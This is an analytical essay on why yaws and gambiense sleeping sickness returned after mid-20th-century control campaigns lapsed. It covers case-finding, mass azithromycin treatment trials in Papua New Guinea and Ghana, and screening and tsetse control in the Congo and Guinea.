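In 1960 WHO's experts set the conditions for ending mass treatment and regular surveys. The last survey had to have reached at least 80% of the population and found no more than 2% with active yaws and no more than 0.5% with infectious yaws. A district of 100,000 people could therefore meet the conditions with 2,000 active cases, 500 of them infectious. If there were still six latent infections for every active case, another 12,000 people would be infected without showing any signs. The experts defined eradication more strictly, as three years without a new local case and no child under five with a positive blood test. Local clinics and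 periodic surveys of schoolchildren were supposed to find and treat the remaining cases.

### How far yaws fell

The campaign's best-known result, a fall from 50 million cases to 2.5 million, compares two estimates, not counts. WHO estimated in 1950 that 160 million people had yaws. In 1953 the yaws specialist C. J. Hackett put the number at 50 to 150 million, and 50 million was in use by the Enugu conference, three years into the campaign. The larger figures may include latent infections.

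The figure of 2.5 million is also uncertain. Asiedu and colleagues give it as the total for yaws and two related diseases at the end of the campaign, whereas Rinaldi gives it as the estimate for the 1990s, when yaws had been returning for some twenty years. It is unlikely to be right for both dates. The historian Nancy Leys Stepan, in Rinaldi (2012), *Yaws Eradication*, attributes such differences to poor reporting and surveillance in many poor countries.

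The estimated 95% reduction, from 50 million cases to 2.5 million, depends more on the final figure than on the starting one. It would be 98% if there had been 160 million cases at the start, but only 80% if 10 million had remained at the end. Local records still leave little doubt that yaws fell steeply. Tonga reported 7,452 cases in 1962, when its campaign began, and its last seven in 1976.

### Why it came back

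Latent infections survived even where the teams followed the rules. In a village of 1,000 people where 4% have active yaws, a team sees 40 patients, but there may also be 240 latent infections. Because the village is below the 5% threshold, the team treats only the patients and their contacts. Suppose, using invented fractions, that this reaches two-thirds of the latent infections and that one in ten of the remaining 80 relapses over the next five years. The village then has eight new infectious children, who can pass the disease to their playmates. A village could therefore look clear at one survey and have yaws again a few years later.

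Finding those eight children would have required return visits, but governments gradually broke up the specialised yaws services and transferred the work to general health care, as several of them also did with sleeping sickness. Asiedu and colleagues write that officials were confident that local health services could find and treat the remaining 5% of cases. But those services were weak, and the remaining cases were scattered among remote communities, which made them harder to find than most of the 95% had been. Governments also had other uses for the experienced mobile teams, which moved on to diseases such as smallpox and cholera, according to *Community-based mass treatment with azithromycin for the elimination of yaws in Ghana* (Abdulai, Agana-Nsiire and colleagues, 2018).

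After the teams left, health services relied on passive case-finding, which means waiting for patients to come to a clinic. A yaws sore often heals without treatment, so parents have little reason to spend a day taking a child there, and if they do go, the nurse has to recognise the disease. Researchers compared five ways of finding yaws in Bankim, a district of Cameroon, between 2012 and 2015, and passive case-finding detected the fewest cases.

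Many countries also stopped classing yaws as a notifiable disease, and from 1990 a number of governments no longer sent figures to WHO. Without figures, a health ministry could not show that it needed money for yaws, including the money to collect figures. By the late 1970s the disease had returned in West Africa, Asia and the Pacific, but nobody had recorded how it grew, so there is no doubling time to compare with those for malaria.

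High coverage alone did not prevent yaws from returning. In Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, teams reached 94% of the indigenous population in 1958, yet a 1989 survey on the island of Tanna found active yaws in 2.3% of about 20,000 people. Lasse Vestergaard of WHO told Rinaldi that in some places mass treatment had reached more than 90% of people but nobody had followed it up, and clinics were reporting more cases again within a few years.

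In the South Pacific, however, *Yaws in the Western Pacific Region* (Capuano and Ozaki, 2011) found that local health workers usually detected outbreaks, including those in Papua New Guinea in 1995 and Vanuatu in 2000. Some may have recognised the disease because they had worked on earlier campaigns. Health authorities then treated the affected area, and information about yaws became scarce again after the outbreak.

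Asiedu, who led WHO's work on yaws, told Rinaldi that the reasons for the failure included "premature integration" into general health services. Stepan argues that campaigns against a single disease succeeded where basic health care already existed. These views are compatible, because a district with a nurse, a vehicle and a yearly school survey could perhaps have taken over the work in 1964, but many of the districts where yaws remained had none of these.

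### Ghana

Ghana's reported cases rose noticeably after the global campaign ended. In 1981 the government started a project, funded by USAID, WHO, UNICEF and the European Economic Community, that combined yaws treatment with yellow fever vaccination. *Yaws Prevalence, Lessons from the Field and the Way Forward* (Agana-Nsiire, Kaitoo and colleagues, 2014) describes the project as short-lived. It ended in 1983, and responsibility for yaws returned to the routine services, which had more pressing work.

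In late 2008 health workers from a new national programme examined the skin of 208,413 children at 547 schools in three districts that had reported many cases. They suspected yaws in 4,006 children, or 1.9%. About half the schools had no cases, but in the worst, 19.5% of the children were affected. The rate was 0.23% in the town of Asamankese and 8.61% in the remote sub-district of Akroso. Relying on the average, or on examinations in towns alone, would have made yaws seem much less serious than it was.

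Agana-Nsiire and colleagues estimate that routine reporting missed 97% of cases, because clinics in the three districts had reported only 135 in the month before the search. The 97% estimate is probably too high. The same districts had reported 16,319 cases from 2005 to 2007, or about 450 a month, so the month they chose was unusually low. Sores also last for months, so the search may have found cases that clinics had recorded earlier. Nobody confirmed the diagnoses in a laboratory, and other infections can look like yaws. But even if clinics had recorded one case in four, routine reports would have been a poor basis for deciding where to send a team.

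In one school, health workers treated 184 children in March 2008. When they returned in October, they found 86 new cases, and five of the children treated in March had sores again. The 86 had presumably been incubating the disease or had latent infections in March, or had caught it since. The March visit would have missed all of them because a skin examination finds only children who have sores that day.

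The programme planned nationwide searches but never received the money for them. Ghana reported 28,080 cases in 2008, 36,326 in 2009 and 19,917 in 2013. Agana-Nsiire and colleagues attribute part of this fall to treatment in the areas the programme reached, and warn that a wider search would have found many more cases. In the 1960s, a malaria programme that tested fewer people likewise appeared closer to success.

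### The Philippines

Yaws once affected 10% to 30% of the population in some provinces of the Philippines. The campaign reduced the rate to 0.4%, and people generally believed yaws was gone. After 1973 doctors no longer had to report it.

In 2000 the dermatologist Belen Dofitas was examining people's skin in Liguasan Marsh, on the southern island of Mindanao, when local health workers sent her patients they thought had yaws. She did not know what it looked like, and the specialists of the 1950s were gone. Dofitas (2023) recalls in *How to find a forgotten disease like yaws* that she told the health department, but nobody tested the patients' blood. In 2017 the department commissioned her to look for the disease. Her team went back to the marsh with photographs, and a midwife who had seen them brought in the first patient. In this study and another in 2020, the researchers visited only 14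 towns and villages and confirmed 19 active or latent cases at six of them.

Nineteen cases are too few to show how common yaws is, and nobody can tell whether it returned to these places or had never left. They do show that the absence of reports after 1973 was very weak evidence that yaws had gone. The Central African Republic last notified WHO of yaws cases in 2012. In *Prospecting for yaws in the Mbaïki Health District*, Piamale, Bohy-Ngombet and colleagues (2023) surveyed 38 villages in 2020 and confirmed 41 cases in 18 of them. One of the two blood tests they used stays positive for life after an infection, and a third test was positive in only 13 patients, so some of the 41 may have had old infections. Even 13 cases among fewer than 2,000 people would be a lot for a country that was reporting none.

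### The second effort

In 1978 the World Health Assembly asked governments to set up control programmes that emphasised active surveillance, both where yaws persisted and where it had disappeared, and to report regularly to WHO. Governments had to find the staff and money for this. Several West African countries, including Ghana, resumed work in the early 1980s.

International experts at a 1980 meeting in the United States judged measles, polio and yaws suitable for eradication, at least regionally, and considered yaws the best candidate. A symposium in Washington followed in 1984, then regional meetings in Indonesia, the Congo and Jordan. Asiedu and colleagues conclude that these meetings were not enough to revive worldwide interest.

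Yaws struggled to attract funding because it rarely killed, its victims were poor and lived far from capital cities, and few people were looking for cases, so reported numbers were low. Where donors did pay, as in Ghana, the work lasted only as long as the project. Eventually only 14 countries kept yaws on their public health agendas. When WHO set up a department for neglected tropical diseases in 2006, yaws was not on its first list. WHO added it after a meeting in 2007, following reports of increasing cases from three of its regions.

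### India's elimination

India eliminated yaws while other countries were neglecting it. Its campaign began in 1996 and covered about seven million people at risk. Every six months, health workers searched village by village for cases and gave penicillin to patients and their household contacts. Residents who reported a suspected case received a cash reward if a blood test confirmed it. The last case was in 2003, and a 2005 survey found no positive blood tests among 3,821 children under five. The government declared yaws eliminated in 2006 but kept searching for cases, and WHO certified the country as free of transmission in 2016.

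India used penicillin and treated contacts, the same methods that had failed to eliminate yaws elsewhere by 1964. It searched for cases for seven years until it found none, and then kept checking. The first campaign therefore cannot have fallen short mainly because it lacked a better drug. India did have advantages, since the seven million people at risk were a small part of a large country with a growing economy and its own public health staff. But most of those at risk lived in remote tribal communities, where economic growth would have been slow to improve hygiene and housing.

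A country could also stay nearly free of yaws with less effort. Fiji found only three cases between 1964 and 1984, although surveys in 1954 had found signs of infection in the blood of 10% to 70% of people, depending on the place. Better access to clinics and the wide use of penicillin for other illnesses may have lowered transmission in some Pacific islands. There may be more such countries, because there was no reason to publish reports where yaws died out. It is therefore uncertain whether yaws returned in most countries that stopped searching, but it returned in enough of them, in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, that a government could not rely on a 95% reduction lasting without continued case-finding.

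### One dose of azithromycin

In 2012 a trial among 250 children in Papua New Guinea showed that a single oral dose of the antibiotic azithromycin cured yaws as well as an injection of penicillin, with cure rates of 96% and 93%. Volunteers can give out the tablets, children do not fear them, and they carry no risk of the severe allergic reactions that penicillin occasionally causes. The same year, WHO adopted a new strategy to eradicate yaws by 2020. Teams would treat everyone in an affected community once, whatever the local prevalence, and return every three to six months to treat any remaining patients and their contacts. Asiedu and colleagues thought eradication might cost as little as $100 million, excluding the medicines.

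Researchers tried the strategy on Lihir, an island in Papua New Guinea with 16,092 residents, starting in April 2013. About 83% took the tablets. Mitjà, Houinei and colleagues (2015) found in *Mass Treatment with Single-Dose Azithromycin for Yaws* that active yaws fell from 2.4% of residents before the treatment to 0.3% six months after it, and was still at 0.3% after a year. Among the children whose blood they tested, latent yaws fell from 18.3% to 6.5%.

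Mitjà, Godornes and colleagues (2018) extended the surveys to 42 months in *Re-emergence of yaws after single mass azithromycin treatment followed by targeted treatment*. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that yaws prevalence fell from 1.8% to 0.1% at 18 months. The starting figure is lower than in the earlier study, presumably because the researchers confirmed cases differently. Yaws began to return after 24 months and had increased significantly by 42 months. The researchers also found the first documented azithromycin-resistant yaws bacteria, and had to cure the infected patients with penicillin injections.

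Lihir had no untreated group for comparison, so the size of the initial fall is less certain than its timing. Yaws returned even though, unlike in most places after 1964, teams kept examining residents every six months and treating the patients they found. The teams looked for sores, but most infected people had none. About 2,700 people had missed the mass treatment, and if latent yaws was as common among them as among the tested children, roughly 500 of them carried it. The drug also does not clear every infection. In another study on Lihir, 88% of young people with latent yaws had blood tests indicating a cure after six months, and 92% after two years.

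The same strategy worked well for at least a year in Ghana's Abamkrom sub-district, which was surrounded by untreated areas with yaws. Abdulai and colleagues report that 89% of the population took the tablets in late 2013. The share of schoolchildren with positive blood tests fell from 10.9% to 2.2%, and the share with active yaws fell from 5.7% to 0.6%. However, the researchers surveyed different schools before and after treatment, and they ended the study after one year, by which time treatment on Lihir had also looked successful.

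### Three rounds against one

The results from Lihir suggested giving everyone the drug several times, to reach people who had missed the first round. John, Beiras and colleagues (2022) tested this on New Ireland, also in Papua New Guinea, in *A Trial of Three Rounds of Mass Drug Administration with Azithromycin*. They randomly assigned 38 wards (groups of three to five villages) to either WHO's strategy or three mass rounds, six months apart.

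| | One mass round, then two rounds for patients and contacts | Three mass rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 30,438 | 26,238 |
| Doses given | 24,848 | 59,852 |
| Active yaws at the start | 0.46% | 0.43% |
| Active yaws at 18 months | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| Latent yaws in children at 18 months | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Drug-resistant cases at 18 months | 0 | 3 |

Active yaws was about three and a half times as common in wards given one round of mass treatment as in wards given three. The wards were assigned at random, so weather, hygiene or other differences between them are unlikely to explain this. Yaws had already begun to rebound in the one-round wards, particularly among children aged six to ten. Preventing one additional active case took about 500 extra doses.

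Latent yaws fell less than expected after three rounds, in which about 75%, 65% and 86% of people took part. If people had missed rounds at random, only about 1% would have missed all three, and latent yaws should have fallen well below half the level in the other wards. Some families probably missed every round, and some children probably caught yaws from neighbouring wards. Some cured children may also still have tested positive.

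Repeated treatment risks creating resistance. Three of the ten cases remaining in the wards that received three mass rounds carried a mutation that makes azithromycin ineffective, compared with none of the 47 cases in the other wards. The numbers are small, but repeated mass treatment is likely to favour resistant bacteria because it kills the susceptible ones. Penicillin still works, but using it would require health workers to give injections in remote villages again, which the new strategy was meant to avoid.

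The trial ended six months after the last round because the Covid-19 pandemic prevented further travel. On Lihir, yaws had also been close to its lowest level 18 months after the first treatment. It is therefore still unknown whether three rounds prevent a return or only delay it.

Xu, Yohogu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated mass drug administration for yaws eradication*, combined six studies and also found that three rounds were most likely to be the best option, but only one of the six, the New Ireland trial, had tested three rounds. Their own study followed a single round in West New Britain province, where teams gave azithromycin with three drugs against parasites. Although only 55% of people took the azithromycin, clinic visits for yaws fell by 41% compared with New Ireland province and stayed lower for the six months of the study.

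### Counting yaws today

Clinic visits for yaws in Papua New Guinea rose from 25,444 in 2017 to 100,165 in 2023, though better reporting may account for part of the increase. The 2023 figure was about 45% of all cases reported worldwide.

WHO lists 152,164 suspected cases from ten countries for 2024. The apparent fall of about a third since 2023 may not be real, because three countries that reported cases for 2023 had not yet reported for 2024. Laboratories confirmed only 996 of the cases, because most countries do not routinely test for yaws. Many of the rest must be other diseases. In the trial on New Ireland, genetic tests found yaws in only 297 of 1,026 suspicious ulcers. But clinics never see many of the children who do have yaws.

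WHO has moved its eradication target from 2020 to 2030. It counts 16 countries as endemic, and India is still the only country it has certified as free of yaws. Eradication requires certifying all the others, including 82 countries, areas and territories that once had the disease and whose current status is unknown.

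## Sleeping sickness after the colonial programmes lapsed

Yaws could return unnoticed partly because it seldom kills, but the authorities also lost sight of sleeping sickness, which kills nearly everyone who goes untreated. Colonial campaigns had almost stopped it by the early 1960s. African countries reported only 4,435 cases in 1964, but 37,991 in 1998. *Human African trypanosomiasis* (Gao, Qian and colleagues, 2020) cites WHO for both figures.

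The single-celled parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* causes sleeping sickness, and tsetse flies spread it when they bite. In eastern and southern Africa, one form makes people ill within weeks and also lives in cattle and wild animals. The western and central African form, *gambiense*, causes more than 90% of cases and lives mostly in people. Simarro, Jannin and Cattand (2008), in *Eliminating Human African Trypanosomiasis*, write that a person can carry this form for months or even years without major symptoms. The parasite first stays in the blood and lymph, then enters the brain, causing severe headaches, personality changes and the disturbed sleep that gives the disease its name.

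*Human African Trypanosomiasis in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (Hasker, Lutumba and colleagues, 2012) cites average durations of 526 days for the first stage and 500 for the second. An untreated patient can therefore infect tsetse flies for nearly three years. Most patients who come to a clinic on their own are already in the second stage, so by the time passive case-finding reaches them, they could have been infecting others for one or two years.

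Active case-finding works by shortening the time people stay infected. Suppose, for illustration, that a team visits a village once a year and finds 70% of the infected people each time. The average infection then lasts about 11 months instead of 34. If people are equally infectious throughout, each case causes about a third as many new ones, so an Rc of 1.6 without screening would fall to about 0.5. Screening does not reduce the number of tsetse flies, so Rc returns to 1.6 when the visits end.

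### Compulsory screening and preventive injections

Around 1900 a sleeping sickness epidemic killed an estimated 300,000 to 500,000 people. Colonial governments responded because they feared losing the labour they needed to exploit Africa's resources, according to Simarro, Diarra and colleagues (2011), in *The Human African Trypanosomiasis Control and Surveillance Programme*. From the 1930s colonial mobile teams went from village to village, examined whole populations and treated everyone they found infected. The teams felt people's necks for swollen glands and looked for parasites under a microscope.

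In the Belgian Congo, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, screening and treatment for sleeping sickness were compulsory. Mulenga, Chenge and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Human African Trypanosomiasis Control Activities into Primary Healthcare Services*, credit this policy with reducing cases from 33,502 in the 1930s to 11,837 in the 1940s. In 1958, screening teams examined about six million people and found 1,218 new cases, or about one in 5,000.

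From about 1945 the campaigns also injected healthy people to prevent infection, first with propamidine and then with pentamidine, which people tolerated better. About two million people in the Congo received an injection every six months. Some campaigns did serious harm. In 1954 contaminated injections caused gangrene among villagers in eastern Cameroon, and some of them died. Treatment was also dangerous, because melarsoprol, the standard drug for the second stage of the disease, is an arsenic compound that can kill the patient.

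Patients who will otherwise die have good reason to accept a dangerous drug, but healthy villagers had much less reason to accept an injection twice a year when teams were finding one infection among 5,000 people. The villagers did not get to choose. The injections may have helped make infection so rare, but they were given alongside screening and treatment, so it is hard to say how much they added.

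Independent governments therefore inherited a method that worked but depended on vehicles, specialised staff, foreign money and the power to order people to attend. Hasker and colleagues call some of the colonial measures "draconian". Health planners later criticised the approach as militaristic and contrasted it with primary health care, in which patients decide whether to come. Most people working on sleeping sickness wanted to combine the two approaches, because patients who feel well will not come on their own.

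### Independence and war

By 1960 the disease affected about one person in 10,000 in the Congo, and officials believed that it would stop spreading, according to *Whose Elimination?*, an article about the country's health workers. They confused the number of cases with Rc, the average number of new infections each case causes while control measures are in place. One in 10,000 of the 12.6 million people at risk (a more recent estimate) is more than a thousand infected people, each able to infect flies for years once nobody was looking for cases.

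The new governments had other priorities and little money. Simarro, Jannin and Cattand add that cases had become rare, and people were less aware of the danger and of how the disease could return. In the Congo the control system collapsed in the early 1960s, and outbreaks had reappeared by 1964, when the total number of cases across Africa was at its lowest of the decade. Belgium then paid for control to resume, and in the late 1960s a new national programme took over, again with specialised teams.

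War interrupted the work elsewhere. *Civil conflict and sleeping sickness in Africa* reports that Angola recorded three new cases in 1974, the year before independence and the start of a long civil war, and 8,275 in 1997. That would mean cases doubled every two years, but three is suspiciously low for the last year of a colonial war. If the true figure for 1974 was 100, cases doubled about every three and a half years.

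South Sudan lost control of sleeping sickness twice. According to *Human African Trypanosomiasis in South Sudan*, control activities from 1920 to 1950 had suppressed the disease, but a civil war that began in 1955 interrupted them, and cases had increased massively by the 1970s. A joint Sudanese and Belgian programme started in 1978 and had the disease under control by the mid-1980s. The second civil war, which began in 1983, then caused the programme to collapse, and reported cases rose higher than ever before. By 1997, up to 19% of people in some south-western communities were infected. This sequence is strong evidence that screening had held the disease down, but war also drove refugees into and out of infested areas, which must also have spread the parasite.

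### The Congo after the aid stopped

The Congo (then called Zaire) lost most of its mobile screening teams before its civil wars of 1996 to 2003, so the effect of the lapse is easier to distinguish there from the effect of war. *Trypanosomiasis Control, Democratic Republic of Congo, 1993–2003* (Lutumba, Robays and colleagues, 2005) reports that foreign aid paid for more than 90% of the programme in the 1980s. Donors withdrew after a massacre of students at the University of Lubumbashi in May 1990, and the number of mobile teams fell from 25 in 1990 to ten from 1991 to 1993. One team can examine about 40,000 people a year.

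| Year | Mobile teams | People screened | New cases | Cases per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | – | About 6 million | 1,218 | 0.2 |
| 1991 | 10 | – | 5,825 | – |
| 1993 | 10 | 705,434 | – | – |
| 1997 | – | – | 25,094 | – |
| 1998 | 33 | 1,472,674 | 26,318 | 17.9 |
| 2000 | – | – | 16,951 | – |
| 2003 | 46 (in 2002) | About 2 million | 10,900 | About 5 |
| 2012 | – | – | 5,968 | – |
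| 2018 | – | – | 660 | – |

New cases stayed below 7,000 a year until the mid-1980s, rising slowly with small peaks in 1970 and 1986. The count dropped in 1990 and 1991, but this did not show an improvement, because the teams had stopped going out. When donors began to pay again in 1993 and 1994, the count rose steeply. They paid through charities, in emergency grants that typically lasted no more than six months. Long-term Belgian aid resumed in 1998.

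Sleeping sickness was already resurging in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the mid-1980s, before the aid stopped (Van Nieuwenhove, Betu-Ku-Mesu and colleagues, 2001, *Sleeping sickness resurgence in the DRC*). After active case-finding broke down between 1990 and 1993, the share of people testing positive reached levels similar to those of the late 1920s. Teams and clinics found 150,591 new cases from 1989 to 1998, more than a third of them in the last two years. The loss of aid probably turned a slow rise into a rapid one, although the country's health services were collapsing at the same time.

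Between 1958 and 1998 the number of new cases rose 22-fold, while cases per 1,000 people screened rose 88-fold. The number of cases understates the growth because teams examined a quarter as many people in 1998 as in 1958. The rate probably overstates it because teams with limited fuel go to the worst villages first, and the 1998 total also includes patients who came to clinics on their own. If the programme had screened six million people in 1998, about as many as in 1958, it would probably have found more than 26,318 cases but fewer than the 107,000 that the 88-fold rise implies.

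After 1998 both figures fell while the number of people screened kept rising, so Lutumba and colleagues conclude that the decline was real. Most of the decline was in Equateur-Nord, where the programme reached more than half the people at risk. In other regions it reached 10% to 20%, and in three of these (Bas-Congo, Kasai and Bandundu) cases did not fall. This pattern is roughly to be expected if screening controls the disease only where it reaches most people.

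### 30,000 reported cases and 300,000 infected people

Sources differ slightly on the number of cases reported in 1998. Gao and colleagues give 37,991, Mulenga and colleagues 37,385, and Hasker and colleagues round it to 40,000. The larger figure of 300,000 comes from a WHO expert committee in 1995. As Simarro, Diarra and colleagues explain, the committee knew that wars had kept health workers out of large areas and judged that the true number of cases was at least ten times the reported number. Countries were then reporting about 30,000 cases a year, so it estimated 300,000. Later authors applied the estimate to 1998.

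The two numbers also measure different things. Countries report the new patients they find in a year, whereas 300,000 was an estimate of the people infected at one time. Since an untreated infection lasts nearly three years, 300,000 infected people correspond to a little over 100,000 new infections a year. By that estimate, the health services were finding roughly one infection in three or four, not one in ten, which would still mean that tens of thousands of people a year were dying of undiagnosed sleeping sickness.

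The factor of ten used to estimate total cases from reported cases was a judgement, not a measurement. WHO lowered it to three in 2006, when teams knew much more about where the disease was. For 2004, WHO had 17,500 reported cases and estimated the total at 50,000 to 70,000.

Medical charities working in neglected areas have found many unreported patients. *Human African Trypanosomiasis in Areas without Surveillance* (Chappuis, Lima and colleagues, 2010) describes a remote part of the north-eastern Congo where no control work had taken place for three decades. Médecins Sans Frontières began testing there in July 2007 and diagnosed 1,570 patients among 46,601 people, or 3.4%. Three-fifths of the patients were in the first stage of the disease, which suggests that the parasite was spreading quickly. The true share of infected people was probably somewhat lower, because 18,559 of those tested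 had come to a clinic themselves and were more likely to be ill. Until the charity arrived, the area had added almost no reported cases to the national total. The work ended in March 2009, when rebels attacked the team.

### How fast it came back

Cases of sleeping sickness rose from 4,435 in 1964 to about 30,000 a year in the late 1990s, an almost sevenfold increase in 34 years, which means they doubled about every 12 years. Using the 1998 peak of 37,991, the doubling time is 11 years. Both rates are extremely slow compared with malaria in Sri Lanka, where cases doubled every 4.8 months.

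Sleeping sickness spreads slowly. If a patient infects flies at a steady rate for 34 months, the generation time is about 17 months, and cases would take two years to double even with an Rc of 1.6. A doubling time of 12 years implies an Rc of only about 1.08, which is hard to believe for places where a fifth of the people became infected. The 12-year figure is an average that includes many years when teams were still suppressing the disease in some countries, and many when nobody was counting cases.

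As with malaria, reported cases can fall because health workers test fewer people. The effect is stronger with *gambiense* sleeping sickness, because hardly any early infections are found without screening. Reported cases can therefore fall while infections rise if screening collapses, as happened in the Congo in 1991. Once screening resumes, reported cases rise faster than infections, because teams find several years of infections at once. From 1991 to 1998 the Congo's reported cases doubled about every three years, but the number of people screened also doubled between 1993 and 1998. Infections in the worst areas therefore probably took longer than three years to double, although they may have doubled faster while nobody was screening.

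### Guinea during the Ebola epidemic

Guinea provides a better measurement of an interruption's effect because researchers surveyed the same district before and after. The colonial campaigns had reduced cases in Guinea from over 10,000 in 1941 to 865 in 1961. From the 1970s the disease returned in a new place, the coastal mangroves, where people went to farm rice, fish, cut wood and extract salt. *Elimination of gambiense human African trypanosomiasis as a public health problem* (Kagbadouno, Camara and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the late 1990s Guinea was the worst-affected country in West Africa.

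The Ebola epidemic began in December 2013 and stopped nearly all of the work. Camara, Ouattara and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of the Ebola outbreak on Trypanosoma brucei gambiense infection medical activities*, write that mobile teams had examined 32,221 people in the two years before it, and examined nobody while it lasted. The authorities took over two of the three treatment centres for Ebola work. Small health centres had just begun using a rapid test for sleeping sickness, but a ban on taking blood there ended the testing after March 2015. Only 13 of the 70 people who had tested positive reached a treatment centre for confirmation. Among patients who started treatment, the share already in the second stage rose from 81% to 96%. (The paper's summary gives 55% for the earlier period, but its patient counts give 81%.)

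| Year | Screened by teams | Tested at clinics | Cases reported | Cases per 1,000 people tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | – | 78 | – |
| 2014 | 0 | – | 33 | – |
| 2015 | 0 | – | 29 | – |
| 2016 | 5,743 | 1,885 | 107 | 14.0 |
| 2017 | 14,442 | 4,897 | 140 | 7.2 |
| 2018 | 21,093 | 8,023 | 73 | 2.5 |

The figures come from Camara, Biéler and colleagues (2021), *Accelerating elimination of sleeping sickness from the Guinean littoral through enhanced screening*. Reported cases fell by more than half during the interruption, then rose to almost twice their earlier level. They rose again between 2016 and 2017, while cases per 1,000 people tested halved. The disease was probably already declining in 2017, and reported cases rose because the teams tested more than twice as many people. Part of the fall in the rate must come from testing people at lower risk, since the programme had started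 in Boffa, the district with most of the cases during the epidemic.

Since 2012, workers in Boffa had been placing small insecticide-soaked screens called tiny targets along the creeks on the eastern side of the district. These attract and kill tsetse flies. Villagers kept replacing the screens through the epidemic, and the number of flies there stayed more than 80% below its original level. The western side had no targets. *Ebola outbreak brings to light an unforeseen impact of tsetse control* (Kagabadouno, Camara and colleagues, 2018), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares surveys on both sides.

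| Side of Boffa | Infected in 2013 | Infected in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| West, no tsetse control | 21 of 2,885 (0.7%) | 69 of 3,448 (2.0%) |
| East, tsetse control continued | 7 of 6,564 (0.1%) | 0 of 799 |

In the west, the share of infected people almost tripled in about three years, a doubling time of roughly two years. In some villages, more than 5% of people were infected. The 2016 teams concentrated on the most affected people, so the true increase may have been smaller. The preprint's text also gives 79 cases instead of 69, which would make the increase slightly larger.

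The eastern result is less conclusive than it looks. The east started with far fewer infections, so even if they had nearly tripled as well, a survey of 799 people would have found only about two, and about one time in ten it would have found none. The case for the targets is also supported by lower fly numbers and by clinic diagnoses during the epidemic, when only two of the 22 Boffa patients came from villages with targets. The preprint warns against concluding that transmission had stopped, but it seems safe to say that tsetse control prevented a return on the scale seen in the west. It could do so without medical staff because the targets reduce bites, and therefore R0, for as long as someone renews them.

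Guinea extended the targets to the rest of the coast between 2016 and 2018. In 2023 Boffa reported a single case, probably a child infected by its mother.

### The second decline

In 1997 the World Health Assembly called for stronger surveillance and control. Drugs were one obstacle. Programmes had been spending up to 46% of their budgets on them, and by 1998 it was uncertain whether manufacturers would keep making them. From 2001 the companies now called Sanofi and Bayer donated drugs and money, and the Congo's supplies did not run short again. Lutumba and colleagues warned that the donations created a new dependence, since one company made the three main drugs.

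Peace in Angola and elsewhere let teams into areas they had been unable to reach. Reported cases fell to 9,688 in 2009 and to 977 in 2018. They halved about every four years after the 1998 peak, roughly three times as fast as they had grown before it. They have stayed below 1,000 a year since 2018, according to *Xeno-monitoring the impact of Vector Control on trypanosome transmission*.

Treatment also became safer. From 2003 to 2006, doctors still treated 88% of second-stage *gambiense* patients with melarsoprol. The alternative, eflornithine, required repeated infusions, and a kit for two patients weighed 40 kilograms. WHO trained national staff to use it, and by 2009 melarsoprol's share had fallen to 38%. Combining eflornithine with nifurtimox tablets halved the cost per patient. Fexinidazole, approved in 2018, is the first all-tablet treatment for both stages, so many patients no longer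 need infusions. Acoziborole, a single-dose treatment, has been through trials in Guinea and the Congo.

WHO validated Guinea as having eliminated the disease "as a public health problem" on 18 January 2025. Togo was the first country to reach this status, in 2020, and Kenya reached it in August 2025. Guinea qualified because it had fewer than one case per 10,000 people in its affected districts from 2019 to 2023, which does not mean that transmission has ended. Around 1960, officials in the Congo believed that the disease would die out at about this level. Current programmes don't rely on this, and WHO aims to end transmission by 2030.

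Guinea found 12 cases in 2024 and 21 in 2025. With numbers this small, the increase could easily be chance. Kagbadouno, Camara and colleagues are encouraged that nobody has found a first-stage patient since 2021, which suggests that the remaining patients caught the disease years ago. This inference is reasonable if the tests detect early infections, as the researchers think likely. Still, Guinea reports the most *gambiense* cases in West Africa, and there is little surveillance in neighbouring Sierra Leone, Liberia and Guinea-Bissau.

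### The punishment of success

Simarro, Jannin and Cattand warned in 2008 of a "punishment of success", in which public and private health institutions would give sleeping sickness lower priority as cases fell and could lose the capacity to control it. In 2011 Simarro, Diarra and colleagues counted nine bilateral aid projects and 38 charity projects between 2000 and 2009, but only one bilateral project and five charity projects in 2010. Comparing a decade with a single year exaggerates the drop. The team also saw the drop as partly good, since there were fewer emergencies and countries were running more of the work themselves.

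The cost of finding each patient rises as the disease becomes rare. In 2011 five mobile units in the Congo's Equateur province, the centre of a major epidemic in the 1990s, examined 144,281 people and found 62 cases. At the national programme's average spending of $1.57 per person screened in 1998–2003, each case would have cost about $3,650 to find, compared with $157 per case in 1993–97. A ministry that ranks its spending by patients treated would cut the teams, even though by then the purpose of screening is to keep cases rare.

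Villagers also become less willing to attend screening as the disease declines. About 96% of those invited in the Congo attended in 1998, when the epidemic was at its worst, but only 78% did in 2002. Hasker and colleagues explain that screening takes time, gives people little privacy and may lead to treatment they fear. In eastern Boffa, few people came to the 2016 survey because sleeping sickness no longer seemed a serious problem there. Clinics can't easily find the cases that screening misses, because the average Congolese person visited a health service only about once in seven years, and in 2015 hardly any ordinary health centres took part in looking for the disease.

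Screening has continued to decline. *The elimination of human African trypanosomiasis* reports that teams examined 2.03 million people in 2021 and 1.57 million in 2022, the lowest two-year total in a decade. Countries had deliberately reduced the number of teams, but financial management problems also contributed. The Congo accounted for 92% of the people examined, so all the other countries together screened fewer than 300,000 in the two years.

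Cases have not risen since the 2008 warning, which is some evidence against it. But a return would take a long time to notice. If a district had ten infected people and the number doubled every two years, it would take 13 years to reach 900, and most of those people would have no symptoms that a nurse would recognise.

### Carriers without symptoms and animals

Nobody knows how much of the parasite survives in places that current methods don't test. Researchers in Guinea have found people with a strong antibody response but no parasites in their blood. Some of them carry the parasite in their skin, where a tsetse fly could pick it up. Pigs and other animals can also carry *gambiense*. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which parasites from people could still infect people after passing between animals through tsetse flies for more than a year.

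Sleeping sickness can be harder to control when animals also carry the parasite. Between 1997 and 2006, reported *gambiense* cases fell by 69%, while cases of the eastern form, which is common in cattle and game, fell by only 21%. Part of the difference arose because only four of the 13 countries with the eastern form were running control programmes. But finding and treating infected people also does little to reduce infection in cattle.

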